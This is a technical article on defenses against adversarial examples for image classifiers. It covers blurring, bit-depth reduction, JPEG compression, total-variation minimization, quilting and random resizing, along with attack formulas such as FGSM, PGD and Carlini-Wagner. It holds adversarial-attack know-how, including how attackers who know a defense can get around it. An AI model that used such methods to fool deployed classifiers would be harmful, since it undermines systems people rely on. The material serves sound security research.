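# Input-preprocessing defenses against adversarial examples: blurring, quantization and compression

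## Adversarial examples and the idea of cleaning the image first

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly and deliberately so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the best-known cases, the attacker shifts a photograph's pixel values by amounts a person can barely see, and a classifier that labeled the original correctly gives the altered version a wrong label, often with high confidence. An input-preprocessing defense tries to remove the attacker's change before the classifier receives the picture, for example by blurring the picture, rounding its colors or compressing it as a JPEG file. Researchers proposed many such defenses from about 2016 onward.

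Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify an image, and found a barely visible one for every sample they tried on every network they studied. On MNIST, a dataset of small grayscale images of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left accuracy at 51%, even though it made the digits hardly readable to a person. An adversarial change can look like faint noise but do far more damage, because the attacker chooses its direction.

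*Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) traces attacks on classifiers back to 2004, when researchers fooled linear spam filters by editing the text of e-mails. It classes adversarial examples as evasion attacks, in which the attacker leaves training alone and manipulates the input to the finished model. The newer literature differs from the earlier work in requiring that the change be as small as possible.

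### Measuring the change and the damage

If x is the original image and x′ is the altered one, the perturbation is δ = x′ − x. An attacker with no limit on δ could always succeed by substituting a different picture, so researchers limit the size of δ, measured with a norm, to a perturbation budget. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of ε lets the attacker change every value by up to ε. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the summed squared changes. The L0 norm is the number of pixels that differ, regardless of how much each one changes.

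The norms can rank two changes in opposite order. Flipping one grayscale pixel from black to white gives an L2 change of 1 and an L-infinity change of 1, the maximum for L-infinity. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 color image by 8/256 gives an L-infinity change of only 0.031 but an L2 change of about 12. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge that none of these norms measures human perception perfectly.

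Papers also state ε in different units, some on the 0–255 scale of stored images and others on a 0–1 scale. L2 conventions vary further. Carlini and Wagner report the plain distance. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, divide it by the L2 norm of the original image. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, normalize it by the number of pixels. L2 budgets of 0.005 in one paper and 0.06 in another therefore may or may not describe perturbations of similar size.

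Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget, and the figure means very little if the attack isn't given. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) reported that a single network for CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten classes) had a robust accuracy of 46% against an attacker who had its weights and more than 64% against weaker attackers who did not.

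Measured robust accuracy is also only an upper bound, since a better attack can lower it. Defensive distillation, which trains a second copy of a network on the softened outputs of the first, reduced the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5% in its published tests. Carlini and Wagner then wrote stronger attacks that succeeded on 100% of images.

### The attacks whose names recur

Nearly all the standard attacks use gradients. An attacker who has a network's weights can compute, for every pixel, whether raising or lowering its value would increase the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. Mądry and colleagues define the attacker's task as finding the perturbation δ in an allowed set S that maximizes the loss L(θ, x + δ, y), where θ is the weights, x is the original image and y is the true label.

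The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, takes one step toward that maximum. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, defined it as

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)),

so that each pixel value moves by ε in whichever direction hurts the classifier. In their demonstration on GoogLeNet, an image classifier, ε was 0.007, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image.

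Iterative FGSM repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size and clips the result back into the budget around x after each step. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced it as the "basic iterative method" in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), changing each pixel by one level out of 255 at each step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is essentially the same procedure. Mądry and colleagues ran it many times from random points inside the budget, found that the runs ended at similar loss values, and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

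*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) looks for the smallest L2 change that alters the label, instead of the worst change within a size limit. It treats the boundaries between classes as flat, steps to the nearest one, recomputes the boundaries, and repeats until the label changes. Its perturbations were on average about five times smaller than FGSM's, and about ten times smaller on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset with a thousand classes.

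Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, often written CW-L2, hands the whole problem to a general-purpose optimizer. It minimizes

‖δ‖² + c · max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ),

where Z gives the network's raw class scores and t is the wrong class the attacker wants. The first term keeps the change small. The second rewards pushing the score of t above every other score, and a search finds the smallest weight c for which the attack succeeds. The parameter κ sets the margin of victory.

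That margin matters for any defense that disturbs the image. DeepFool stops when the label flips, then enlarges the perturbation by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary. With κ at 0, CW-L2 also stops close to the boundary. A slight nudge may restore the original label of such barely misclassified images. Carlini and Wagner's optimizer worked with continuous values, but a stored image holds only whole numbers from 0 to 255, and rounding to those numbers slightly damaged the attack. Where the damage mattered, they repaired it by searching over single-pixel changes, which never failed. Rounding to 256 levels is about the mildest quantization there is, but it already shows a pattern that recurs in later work, in which a transformation disturbs an attack that did not anticipate it and an attacker who knows about the transformation can work around it.

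### Why a mild disturbance might undo an attack

An early explanation of adversarial examples gave the cleaning idea some theoretical support. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples occupy low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would hardly ever hit. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line yet make up a negligible share of it. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) illustrates the analogy with a toy classifier that is right on every irrational number and wrong on every rational one. If real classifiers worked like that, cleaning would be easy, since almost any small random shift would turn a rational number into an irrational one. However, the same paper notes that nobody had explained why a trained network would learn such a strange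 rule.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that the networks are too linear. If a linear unit has weights over n pixel values, changing each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute weight. The shift grows with n, so many invisible changes can add up to a large one. If the signs were random, the changes would mostly cancel, and the typical shift would grow only with the square root of n. For an image with 150,000 values and weights of similar size, matching the signs makes the shift several hundred times larger.

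On this view, the attack depends on coordinated changes across the whole image, which also seems fragile because scrambling the pattern would make the sum collapse. Goodfellow and colleagues also remarked that a sensible classifier should ignore changes smaller than the precision of its input. Rounding the input more coarsely is a natural extension of that idea. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) hypothesized that images carry more color precision than classification needs, so reducing it would leave attackers less room without hurting accuracy.

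But the linear account gives at least as much reason to doubt that small changes to the image will undo an attack. Adding random noise to an adversarial image adds a second pattern whose expected effect on the unit is zero, so the attacker's shift remains. A useful transformation has to remove most or all of the perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues also argued against the idea that adversarial examples lie in fine pockets. When they moved an image along the FGSM direction, the wrong label held over a wide, unbroken range of step sizes, so the direction mattered much more than the exact point.

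Transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another, is also evidence against the view that adversarial perturbations are fragile, though the first measurements were mixed. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial digits for one network and fed them to a second with different layer sizes and to a third trained on entirely different images. The second network misclassified 26.2% of them and the third only 5.9%. Enlarging the same perturbations from a standard deviation of about 0.06 to 0.1 raised the error rates to 98% and 43%, while random noise of that size caused error rates below 3%. In these tests, the smallest perturbations often failed to transfer, but somewhat larger ones transferred much more often.

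Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images and photographed them with a phone, without controlling light or angle, to test whether the variation would destroy perturbations that rely on "subtle, fine co-adaptation of exact pixel values". A large fraction of the images were still misclassified, although the attacks had not been designed to account for the camera.

Neither explanation has settled the matter. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) cites the discovery that adversarial examples form dense regions as evidence against the pockets. Under the linear account, an image and its FGSM version should fall in the same linear piece of the network, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a test in which they did not. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), a survey, cites two studies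 suggesting that deeper networks are harder to fool than shallow ones. It uses one as evidence against the idea that high non-linearity creates the pockets, and the other as evidence against the linear account. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) reviews the existing explanations and finds none of them simple, intuitive and testable. The theory therefore gave people a reason to try cleaning images but no assurance that it would work.

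### Transforming first, classifying second

A preprocessing defense places a transformation g in front of a classifier f, so that the system computes f(g(x)) instead of f(x). According to Guo and colleagues, a good g should remove the perturbation, keep enough of the image for correct classification, and still work when the attacker knows something about g.

The first two demands conflict. If g returns the image unchanged, it preserves the content but also the perturbation, and if it returns a blank gray square, it removes both. Practical choices of g fall between these extremes and usually reduce accuracy on clean images. Athalye and colleagues describe the usual compromise as g(x) ≈ x, meaning that the output stays close enough to the input for a classifier trained on ordinary images to work on it. They went on to show that this closeness also helps the attacker.

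The appeal of preprocessing was largely practical. Guo and colleagues divide defenses into model-specific ones, which change how the network learns, and model-agnostic ones, which only change the input. The leading model-specific method, adversarial training, trains the network on adversarial examples that an attack such as PGD generates anew throughout training, which multiplies the computation required. Mądry and colleagues found that it also needs considerably larger networks. A median filter or a JPEG encoder takes almost no computation and fits in front of any classifier, including one whose owner cannot retrain it. In practice the two categories overlapped, because Guo and colleagues got their best results from networks trained on transformed images.

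To meet their third requirement, they wanted g to be complicated, non-differentiable and, if possible, random. An attacker who cannot compute a gradient through g, or cannot predict its output, should find it hard to optimize against f(g(x)).

### What the attacker knows

Whether preprocessing protects a model depends on what the attacker knows. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge for systems that try to detect adversarial inputs, and the same levels apply to preprocessing.

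The unaware attacker has the least knowledge and attacks f without knowing that g exists, a setting many papers call oblivious or static. An attacker with partial knowledge might know that the system compresses its inputs as JPEG but not at what quality, or might know what kind of images the defender trained on. The fully aware attacker knows f and g and designs an adaptive attack against the pair. If g is random, this attacker knows the possible transformations and their probabilities, but not which one the system will draw for a given image.

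An unaware attacker produces adversarial examples for f, so testing against one measures whether those examples transfer to f(g(x)). It doesn't show whether f(g(x)) has adversarial examples of its own, which an adaptive attacker searches for. Security engineers have long preferred the adaptive test, following Kerckhoffs's principle from 1883, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Athalye and colleagues add that an attacker needs only one method that succeeds, while a defender has to show that none can.

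The labels in the literature do not follow this ladder reliably. "White-box", "gray-box" and "black-box" run together what the attacker knows about the model and what the attacker knows about the defense, and papers combine the two in different ways. *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022) and the review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) disagree with Guo and colleagues, and with each other:

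| Label | Where | What the attacker has |
|---|---|---|
| Gray-box | Guo and colleagues | The model's architecture and weights, but no knowledge of the defense |
| Black-box | *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* | The undefended model to attack, but no knowledge of the defense |
| Gray-box | *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* | Limited knowledge of the model, such as its training data |
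| Black-box | *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* | Only the model's inputs and outputs |
| White-box | Athalye and colleagues | The model and the defense, except the random draws made at test time |

The first two rows describe much the same attacker under different names. In their abstract, Guo and colleagues report that their best defense eliminates 60% of strong gray-box attacks and 90% of strong black-box attacks. The two settings differ in whether the attacker has the weights of the defended network. Neither attack took the transformation into account, so both figures belong at the weakest level of attack, even though the gray-box label can suggest a well-informed attacker.

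## How each transformation changes an image

Most of the transformations that researchers apply to images before classifying them come from ordinary image processing, where people use them to remove noise, shrink files or synthesize textures. Such a transformation g can reduce, remove, move or amplify a small change to the input. For several of them, the effect depends as much on the original image as on the change. Pixel values below run from 0 to 1, except for JPEG, which works on the stored values from 0 to 255.

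### Bit-depth reduction

With 8 bits for each red, green and blue value, a stored photograph can show about 16 million colors. Bit-depth reduction keeps fewer bits. To go down to i bits, *Feature Squeezing* multiplies each value by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds to the nearest whole number, and divides by 2ⁱ − 1 again:

g(x) = round((2ⁱ − 1) · x) / (2ⁱ − 1).

The output stays on the 0–1 scale, so the classifier needs no modification. Guo and colleagues used 3 bits, which makes the multiplier 7 and limits the output to eight values: 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1.

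Quantizing a pixel to eight levels multiplies its value by 7, rounds to the nearest integer and divides by 7. Suppose an attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.031 lowers a pixel from 0.40 to 0.369. The products, 2.80 and 2.58, both round to 3, so both values become 3/7, or 0.429, and quantization removes the attacker's change. If the pixel starts at 0.37, the same attack lowers it to 0.339. The products, 2.59 and 2.37, round to 3 and 2, so the output drops from 0.429 to 0.286. This drop of 0.143 is more than four times the attacker's change.

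Rounding thus erases some changes and enlarges others, depending on how close the original value lies to the threshold between two levels. If pixel values are spread evenly over the scale, the share that crosses a threshold when the attacker shifts them all by 8/256 (0.031) in one direction is easy to work out:

| Bits per value | Levels | Gap between levels | Share of values that change level |
|---|---|---|---|
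| 1 | 2 | 1.000 | 3% |
| 3 | 8 | 0.143 | 22% |
| 4 | 16 | 0.067 | 47% |
| 5 | 32 | 0.032 | 97% |

In every row, the share multiplied by the gap comes to 0.031. So for evenly spread values, rounding leaves the average shift unchanged but concentrates it in fewer pixels, each of which moves further. This is a problem for the defense if the linear explanation of adversarial examples is right, because the input to a unit that sums thousands of pixels would change by about as much with rounding as without it, provided that a pixel's distance from a threshold is unrelated to its weight.

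Pixel values in real images are not evenly spread, and rounding works best when they are far from any threshold. MNIST digits are the extreme case, since most of their pixels are close to pure black or white. *Feature Squeezing* reduced them to 1 bit with a cutoff at 0.5, so a pixel at 0.05 must increase by 0.45 before its output changes. The 1-bit digits look nearly identical to the originals.

Color photographs tolerate less reduction in bit depth. Going from 8 bits per channel to 1 leaves a grayscale pixel with 1/128 of its possible values, but a color pixel with 1/2,097,152 of its possible colors. *Feature Squeezing* tested 4 and 5 bits on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and reports that people can hardly tell a 4-bit picture from the original but do notice a loss below that. Guo and colleagues chose 3 bits, which is low enough for people to notice the loss. Rounding to 3 bits alone moves a value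 by up to 0.071, more than twice the budget in the example.

An attacker who knows about the rounding can exploit it. Against the 1-bit filter, *Feature Squeezing* describes an image in which every pixel is either 0.49 or 0.51. It looks like a plain gray square to a person, but the filter turns it into whatever black-and-white picture the attacker wants. For this reason, the paper proposes running the classifier on both the original image and a "squeezed" (rounded or smoothed) version, rather than on the squeezed version alone, and rejecting the input when the two predictions differ by more than a set threshold. A companion note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), defines the difference as the L1 distance between the two predictions, which is the sum of the absolute differences in their class scores.

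### Median filtering and other kinds of blur

A median filter slides a small window over the image and replaces each pixel with the median of the pixels in the window. *Feature Squeezing* used windows of 2×2 and 3×3 pixels. Where a window extended past the edge of the image, it mirrored the image to fill the gap.

A 2×2 median filter needs two conventions, because its window has no center pixel and its four values have no single middle one. The SciPy filter that Xu and colleagues used replaces the lower-right pixel and takes the larger of the two middle values as the median. Each pixel therefore becomes the second-largest value among itself and its neighbors above, to the left, and to the upper left.

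A window with the values 0.50, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.52 has a median of 0.51. If an attacker raises one of the 0.51s to 1, the median becomes 0.52. If the attacker lowers it to 0, the median stays at 0.51. An isolated extreme value is always at one end when the values are sorted, so the filter never selects it. Image-processing textbooks recommend the median for "salt-and-pepper" noise (scattered white and black pixels) for the same reason.

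Attacks that minimize the L0 norm change few pixels, but can change them a lot. In *Feature Squeezing*'s tests, Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack changed only 0.3% to 0.5% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures, but the largest change in each picture averaged about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reducing the bit depth does little to remove a change that large, because the change crosses several rounding thresholds whatever the pixel's original value. A median filter can remove it completely if the altered pixels are far enough apart.

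Attacks with an L-infinity budget instead change nearly every pixel by a little. If all four pixels in the median filter's window go up by ε, so does the median. If some go up and others go down, some of the perturbation cancels. The median can never move by more than the largest change inside the window, so the filter, unlike rounding, cannot enlarge a small L-infinity perturbation.

The filter keeps the edges of objects sharp but alters fine detail. With the 2×2 convention, a dark line one pixel wide on a bright background disappears, because every window that touches it holds two dark and two bright pixels and the filter picks a bright one. A bright line one pixel wide on a dark background becomes two pixels wide. Larger windows remove more detail, and a window as large as the whole picture would reduce it to roughly a single color.

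A mean filter, or box blur, replaces each pixel with the plain average of its window. A Gaussian blur uses a weighted average in which nearer pixels count for more. In the window above, raising one 0.51 to 1 moves the mean from 0.51 to 0.63. Four windows contain that pixel, so the mean filter spreads the attacker's change across four output pixels, a quarter to each, without reducing the total.

Averaging is better suited than median filtering to removing fine patterns that alternate in sign. A 2×2 mean removes a checkerboard of +ε and −ε, since each window holds two of each. On a flat background, the 2×2 median turns the same checkerboard into a uniform brightening by ε. The mean and the Gaussian blur are also linear, so g(x + δ) = g(x) + g(δ), and their effect on the perturbation doesn't depend on the image. The effect of a median filter does depend on the image, because the image's pixel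 values help determine which value is the median.

Non-local means, the second kind of smoothing in *Feature Squeezing*, averages pixels that look alike instead of pixels that are merely close together. For each small patch, the algorithm searches a larger area for similar patches and replaces the center with their weighted average. The setting "11-3-4" means a search area of 11×11 pixels, patches of 3×3 pixels and a filter strength of 4. The filter strength controls how quickly the weight drops as patches become less alike. *Feature Squeezing* used OpenCV software, which converts the image to a color space that separates lightness from color, then denoises the two separately.

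The method assumes that noise has a mean of zero, so averaging many similar patches cancels the noise while preserving edges. Sensor noise fits this assumption reasonably well, but an attacker's perturbation may not, because the attacker can push similar patches in the same direction.

### JPEG compression

JPEG also rounds, but it rounds the strengths of wave patterns instead of individual pixel values. Compressing and decoding an image takes the following steps.

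1. The encoder converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel (luma, Y) and two color channels (chroma, Cb and Cr).
2. It usually halves the resolution of the two color channels in both directions, so that four pixels share one color value. The usual name for this is 4:2:0 subsampling.
3. It cuts each channel into blocks of 8×8 values and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites the 64 values as 64 coefficients. Each coefficient is the strength of one cosine pattern, from uniform brightness to the finest alternation.
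4. It divides each coefficient by its own step size from a quantization table and rounds the result to a whole number.
5. It stores the whole numbers with a lossless code.
6. The decoder multiplies them by the same step sizes and reverses the other steps.

For a block of values f(x, y), with 128 subtracted from each beforehand, the coefficient for vertical frequency u and horizontal frequency v is

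F(u, v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σₓ Σᵧ f(x, y) cos((2x+1)uπ/16) cos((2y+1)vπ/16),

where x numbers the rows and y the columns, and C is 1/√2 for frequency 0 and 1 otherwise. The DCT alone loses nothing, apart from small numerical errors. The losses come from step 2, from step 4, and from smaller roundings elsewhere. *Dual JPEG Compatibility* (2024), a paper on image forensics, points out that most software rounds the color conversion to whole numbers too, so not even that step is exactly reversible. At quality 100, every step size is 1, but the encoder still rounds.

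An annex to the JPEG standard (ISO/IEC, 1993) gives two tables of quantization steps, which came from experiments on what people can see. In the brightness table, the step is 16 for the uniform pattern, as low as 10 for some slow variation, and around 100 for the finest patterns. In the color table, 51 of the 64 entries are 99. The annex offers both tables only as examples, but they have become common defaults. The widely used video program FFmpeg, for instance, contains the same brightness table in *jpegquanttables.c*.

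Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) compressed images at quality 75 in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, and Guo and colleagues later did the same. Under the scaling rule of the Independent JPEG Group, which writes the libjpeg software, quality 75 halves the step sizes in the JPEG standard's example tables. ISO/IEC notes that at half the example values, the decoded picture is usually almost indistinguishable from the source. However, *Quantization Guided JPEG Artifact Correction* (2020) explains that the standard doesn't define how to turn a quality number into a table, and that the file stores only the table. Two defenses at quality 75 could therefore round differently if they ran on different software.

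To see what the rounding does to a perturbation, suppose that the attacker changes every brightness value in a block by 8 levels out of 255, up or down. The DCT preserves the sum of squares, so if the attacker's pattern is spread evenly over all frequencies, each coefficient moves by about 8. The table applies a change of +8 to a few coefficients that I chose for illustration, with the step sizes of quality 75:

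| Coefficient (u, v) | Step | Original | Decoded | Altered | Decoded | Change after JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), uniform brightness | 8 | 235 | 232 | 243 | 240 | +8 |
| (0, 1), slow variation | 6 | −20 | −18 | −12 | −12 | +6 |
| (0, 4), medium detail | 12 | 5 | 0 | 13 | 12 | +12 |
| (4, 4), fine detail | 34 | 3 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| (4, 4), in another block | 34 | 15 | 0 | 23 | 34 | +34 |
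| (7, 7), finest detail | 50 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

JPEG keeps slow variation almost intact and removes most weak fine detail, whether it comes from the original picture or the attacker. At quality 75, 43 of the 64 quantization steps for brightness are larger than 16, so a change of 8 to one of those coefficients rounds away if the coefficient is near zero. The fourth and sixth rows show the original picture losing weak detail. The fifth row shows the same effect as the pixel example for bit-depth reduction, where a value near a threshold jumps a whole step.

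JPEG can delete a fine pattern or amplify it. On a flat mid-gray block, a checkerboard of ±3 brightness levels has a (7, 7) coefficient of about 20, which is less than half the quantization step of 50, so it rounds to zero and the checkerboard disappears. A checkerboard of ±4 has a coefficient of about 26, which rounds up to a full step. The decoded pattern then reaches ±12 in the middle of the block, three times the amplitude the attacker added.

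Compression weakens changes in color more than changes in brightness. Raising a pixel's red value by 8 and lowering its green value by 4 barely changes its brightness, so nearly all of the perturbation goes into the two color channels. The encoder averages these channels over four pixels and then divides them by larger steps than it uses for brightness.

Dziugaite and colleagues had another reason to expect JPEG compression to help. Datasets such as ImageNet consist of JPEG files, so a network trained on them learns only from compressed pictures. An adversarial perturbation probably moves a picture out of this set, which they call the "JPG subspace", and compressing it again might move it back. They offered this as a hypothesis and said it needed more study. One weakness is that they resized and cropped each picture before attacking it. This shifted the picture off the 8×8 grid of its original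 file, so even before the attack it was no longer quite a JPEG image.

### Total-variance minimization

Total-variance minimization, more often called total variation minimization, discards a random part of the image and rebuilds the image as smoothly as the remaining part allows. Guo and colleagues drop each pixel value with probability 0.5, separately for each color channel. In a 224×224 color image, this removes about 75,000 of the 150,528 values.

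Their text and their equation disagree about the random draw X. According to the text, the defense keeps a value where X = 1, but the equation multiplies the difference between the old and the new picture by 1 − X, so only values with X = 0 count. The formula below follows the text, with m = 1 for a kept value and m = 0 for a dropped one. At a dropout probability of 0.5, the choice makes no practical difference, because the kept and the dropped values follow the same distribution. The defense then looks for the picture z that minimizes

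‖m ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z),

where x is the input picture, ⊙ multiplies value by value, and λ is 0.03. The first term keeps z close to the input wherever a value survived. TV(z), the total variation, measures how much z varies between neighbors:

TV(z) = Σₖ [ Σᵢ ‖z(i,·,k) − z(i−1,·,k)‖₂ + Σⱼ ‖z(·,j,k) − z(·,j−1,k)‖₂ ].

For each color channel k, the total variation term adds up the Euclidean length of the difference between each row i and the row above, and between each column j and the column to its left. The first term doesn't apply at the dropped positions, so the algorithm fills them in from their surroundings. At the kept positions, the algorithm can still move a value away from the input if the gain in smoothness outweighs the increase in the first term.

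A row of eight pixels shows why this penalty works against small perturbations. If the row alternates between 0.531 and 0.469, its total variation is seven differences of 0.062, or 0.43. If it is flat except for one sharp edge from 0.2 to 0.8, its total variation is 0.6. The faint alternation adds nearly as much to the penalty as the strong edge, but flattening it changes each pixel by only 0.031, while removing the edge would change each by 0.3. A minimizer that balances closeness to the input against smoothness will therefore remove the alternation long before the edge.

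The objective is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck in a false minimum. Guo and colleagues wrote a special-purpose solver based on the split Bregman method, which treats the differences between neighboring pixels as separate variables. The solver alternates between updating the image and shrinking these variables, and stops when the variables match the actual differences in the image.

Guo and colleagues argue that the rebuilt picture is free of the perturbation because adversarial perturbations "tend to be small and localized". FGSM's perturbations are small, but they change nearly every pixel, so the half of the values that the defense keeps still contains the attack. The smoothing therefore has to remove most of the perturbation. In their example picture, the perturbation nearly vanished in the background, but in regions with a lot of texture the minimization changed the structure of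 the picture itself. They expected these changes to do limited harm because no attacker had designed them.

### Image quilting

Image quilting, a technique from 2001, synthesizes an image from small patches of other images, so the output contains none of the attacker's pixels. Guo and colleagues built a database of one million 5×5-pixel patches drawn at random from ImageNet's clean training images. For each point on a grid laid over the input, the algorithm compares the patch there with the database, pixel by pixel, and finds the K nearest patches. It then places one of these, chosen at random, in the output.

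Neighboring patches overlap, and pasting them together directly would leave visible seams. In each overlap, the algorithm computes a minimum graph cut. It treats the pixels as nodes in a graph, weights each link by how badly the two patches mismatch there, and switches from one patch to the other along the line that cuts links with the lowest total weight.

Quilting builds its output only from database pixels that the attacker never modified, but the attacker can still influence which patches the algorithm chooses. A 5×5 color patch is a list of 75 numbers, and changing each by at most 0.031 moves the patch by at most 0.27 in Euclidean distance. Often the nearest database patch stays the same, and the output is then exactly what the clean image would have produced. If two database patches are almost equally close, a small change can replace one with the other, and all 75 numbers change at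 once. Quilting is therefore a kind of rounding, with a million permitted patches instead of eight permitted levels, and it likewise either removes a small change or enlarges it.

Quilting also degrades clean images, as other kinds of rounding do. A million patches cannot match every detail, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge the visible quantization errors. In their images, the difference between the transformed original and the transformed adversarial picture was smaller with quilting than with total-variance minimization in textured regions, but larger in smooth ones, so they regarded the two defenses as inherently different.

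### Cropping, resizing and padding

The remaining transformations change the perturbation's position and spatial scale but barely change its magnitude. The theory is that an attack depends on its exact position relative to the network's filters.

Guo and colleagues took 30 random crops of 90×90 pixels from each 224×224 image, enlarged each crop back to 224×224, and averaged the network's predictions over all 30. Each crop covers about 16% of the image and is enlarged roughly 2.5 times, so a perturbation that alternated from pixel to pixel now alternates every two or three pixels. This goes slightly beyond the f(g(x)) scheme because the classifier runs 30 times on different crops. Networks tolerate such crops fairly well because their training usually includes randomly cropped and rescaled images, as it did here.

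Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, made much gentler changes. Their defense resizes a 299×299 image to r×r pixels, where r is a random whole number from 299 to 330. It then places the image at a random position in a 331×331 frame and fills the rest with zeros. The network classifies the larger image without retraining. Xie and colleagues kept the range narrow, enlarging each side by at most about 10%, because accuracy on clean images would otherwise fall.

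The number of different outcomes follows from counting the positions. A picture of width r leaves 331 − r spare columns. The number of zero columns on its left can be anything from 0 to 331 − r, which makes 332 − r choices. The same holds for the rows, so each size allows (332 − r)² positions. At r = 299 there are 33² = 1,089 positions, and at r = 330 there are only 2² = 4. Adding up all the sizes gives

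Σᵣ₌₂₉₉³³⁰ (332 − r)² = 2² + 3² + … + 33² = 12,528.

The count makes the defense look more varied than it is, because many patterns differ only by a one-pixel shift and the patterns are not equally likely. If the defense draws the size and then the position uniformly at random, each of the four positions at r = 330 comes up on average once in 128 draws, and each position at r = 299 about once in 35,000.

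Xie and colleagues expected the method to work mainly against iterative attacks. They thought these attacks fit the perturbation so closely to one network that a small change in the input's layout can make it ineffective. One-step attacks such as FGSM fit less closely and transfer better, so the researchers proposed combining the randomization with adversarial training.

### Gradients and randomness

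Guo and colleagues wanted a defense to be non-differentiable and random, and the transformations differ on both counts.

| Transformation | Gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Bit-depth reduction | Zero almost everywhere, because the output moves in steps | No |
| Median filter | Passes to the one pixel whose value becomes the output | No |
| Mean and Gaussian blur | Exists everywhere | No |
| Non-local means | Exists in the exact formula | No |
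| JPEG | Zero almost everywhere, because of the rounding | No |
| Total-variance minimization | No direct formula, since a solver finds the output | Yes, in the dropped values |
| Image quilting | Zero almost everywhere, because the choice of patch jumps | Only if K is above 1 |
| Cropping and rescaling | Exists for any given crop | Yes, in the crop positions |
| Random resizing and padding | Exists for any given pattern | Yes, in the size and position |

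Only the rounding step in JPEG blocks the gradient, which is a narrower obstacle than the table suggests. *The Rate-Distortion-Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) notes that the color conversion and the DCT are both matrix multiplications with well-defined derivatives. The paper uses a differentiable version of JPEG to optimize quantization tables by gradient descent.

Whether quilting is random depends on K, the number of nearest patches it chooses from. Guo and colleagues called both total-variance minimization and quilting "inherently random", but their first two experiments used K = 1, which always selects the nearest patch, so with a fixed database quilting gave the same output every time. They chose at random among the ten nearest patches only in the later experiments.

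## Measurements of the perturbations: are they fragile high-frequency noise?

The early case for preprocessing rested on two claims. The first was that adversarial perturbations are fragile, so almost any processing of the image spoils them. The second was that they consist of high spatial frequencies, meaning fine detail that changes from one pixel to the next, so a filter that removes fine detail also removes the attack. Many papers did not separate these claims, but fragility depends on how far the altered image lies past the boundary where its label changed, while frequency describes the pattern that the attacker added. A smooth perturbation can be fragile if it barely moves the image past that boundary, and a fine-grained one can survive processing if it is strong enough.

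Dziugaite and colleagues weighed their "JPG subspace" hypothesis, that JPEG compression in particular removes a perturbation, against the simpler possibility that almost any processing would. They recorded the change that JPEG made to each adversarial image, shuffled its values randomly across the pixels, and added the shuffled change to the image in place of the real one. This "JPG noise" was as large as the real change but lacked its spatial arrangement. The images stayed adversarial, and the network gave the original label even less probability than before. The perturbations, made with FGSM, were therefore not so fragile that almost any processing would remove them. They suggested testing the JPG subspace hypothesis by examining the DCT of adversarial images, but left this to later work.

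### How to measure a perturbation's spectrum

The spatial frequency of a pattern is the number of times it goes from light to dark and back across the image. In an image 224 pixels wide, the finest pattern alternates at every pixel and completes 112 cycles, while one that brightens and darkens gradually across the whole width completes one.

To find the frequencies in a perturbation δ, researchers usually apply the two-dimensional Fourier transform,

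F(u, v) = Σₘ Σₙ δ(m, n) · e^(−2πi(um/M + vn/N)),

where M and N are the image's height and width. The magnitude |F(u, v)| is the strength of the wave with u cycles in one direction and v in the other, and its square is the power. Researchers average the result over many images. They then show it as a map with low frequencies in the center, or reduce it to a curve by grouping the frequencies into rings around the center.

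The shape of the curve depends on whether a paper sums or averages the power in each ring. Outer rings contain more frequencies, with about four times as many in the octave from 56 to 112 cycles as in the octave from 28 to 56. Random noise with equal strength at every frequency therefore gives a flat curve when the power is averaged and a rising curve when it is summed.

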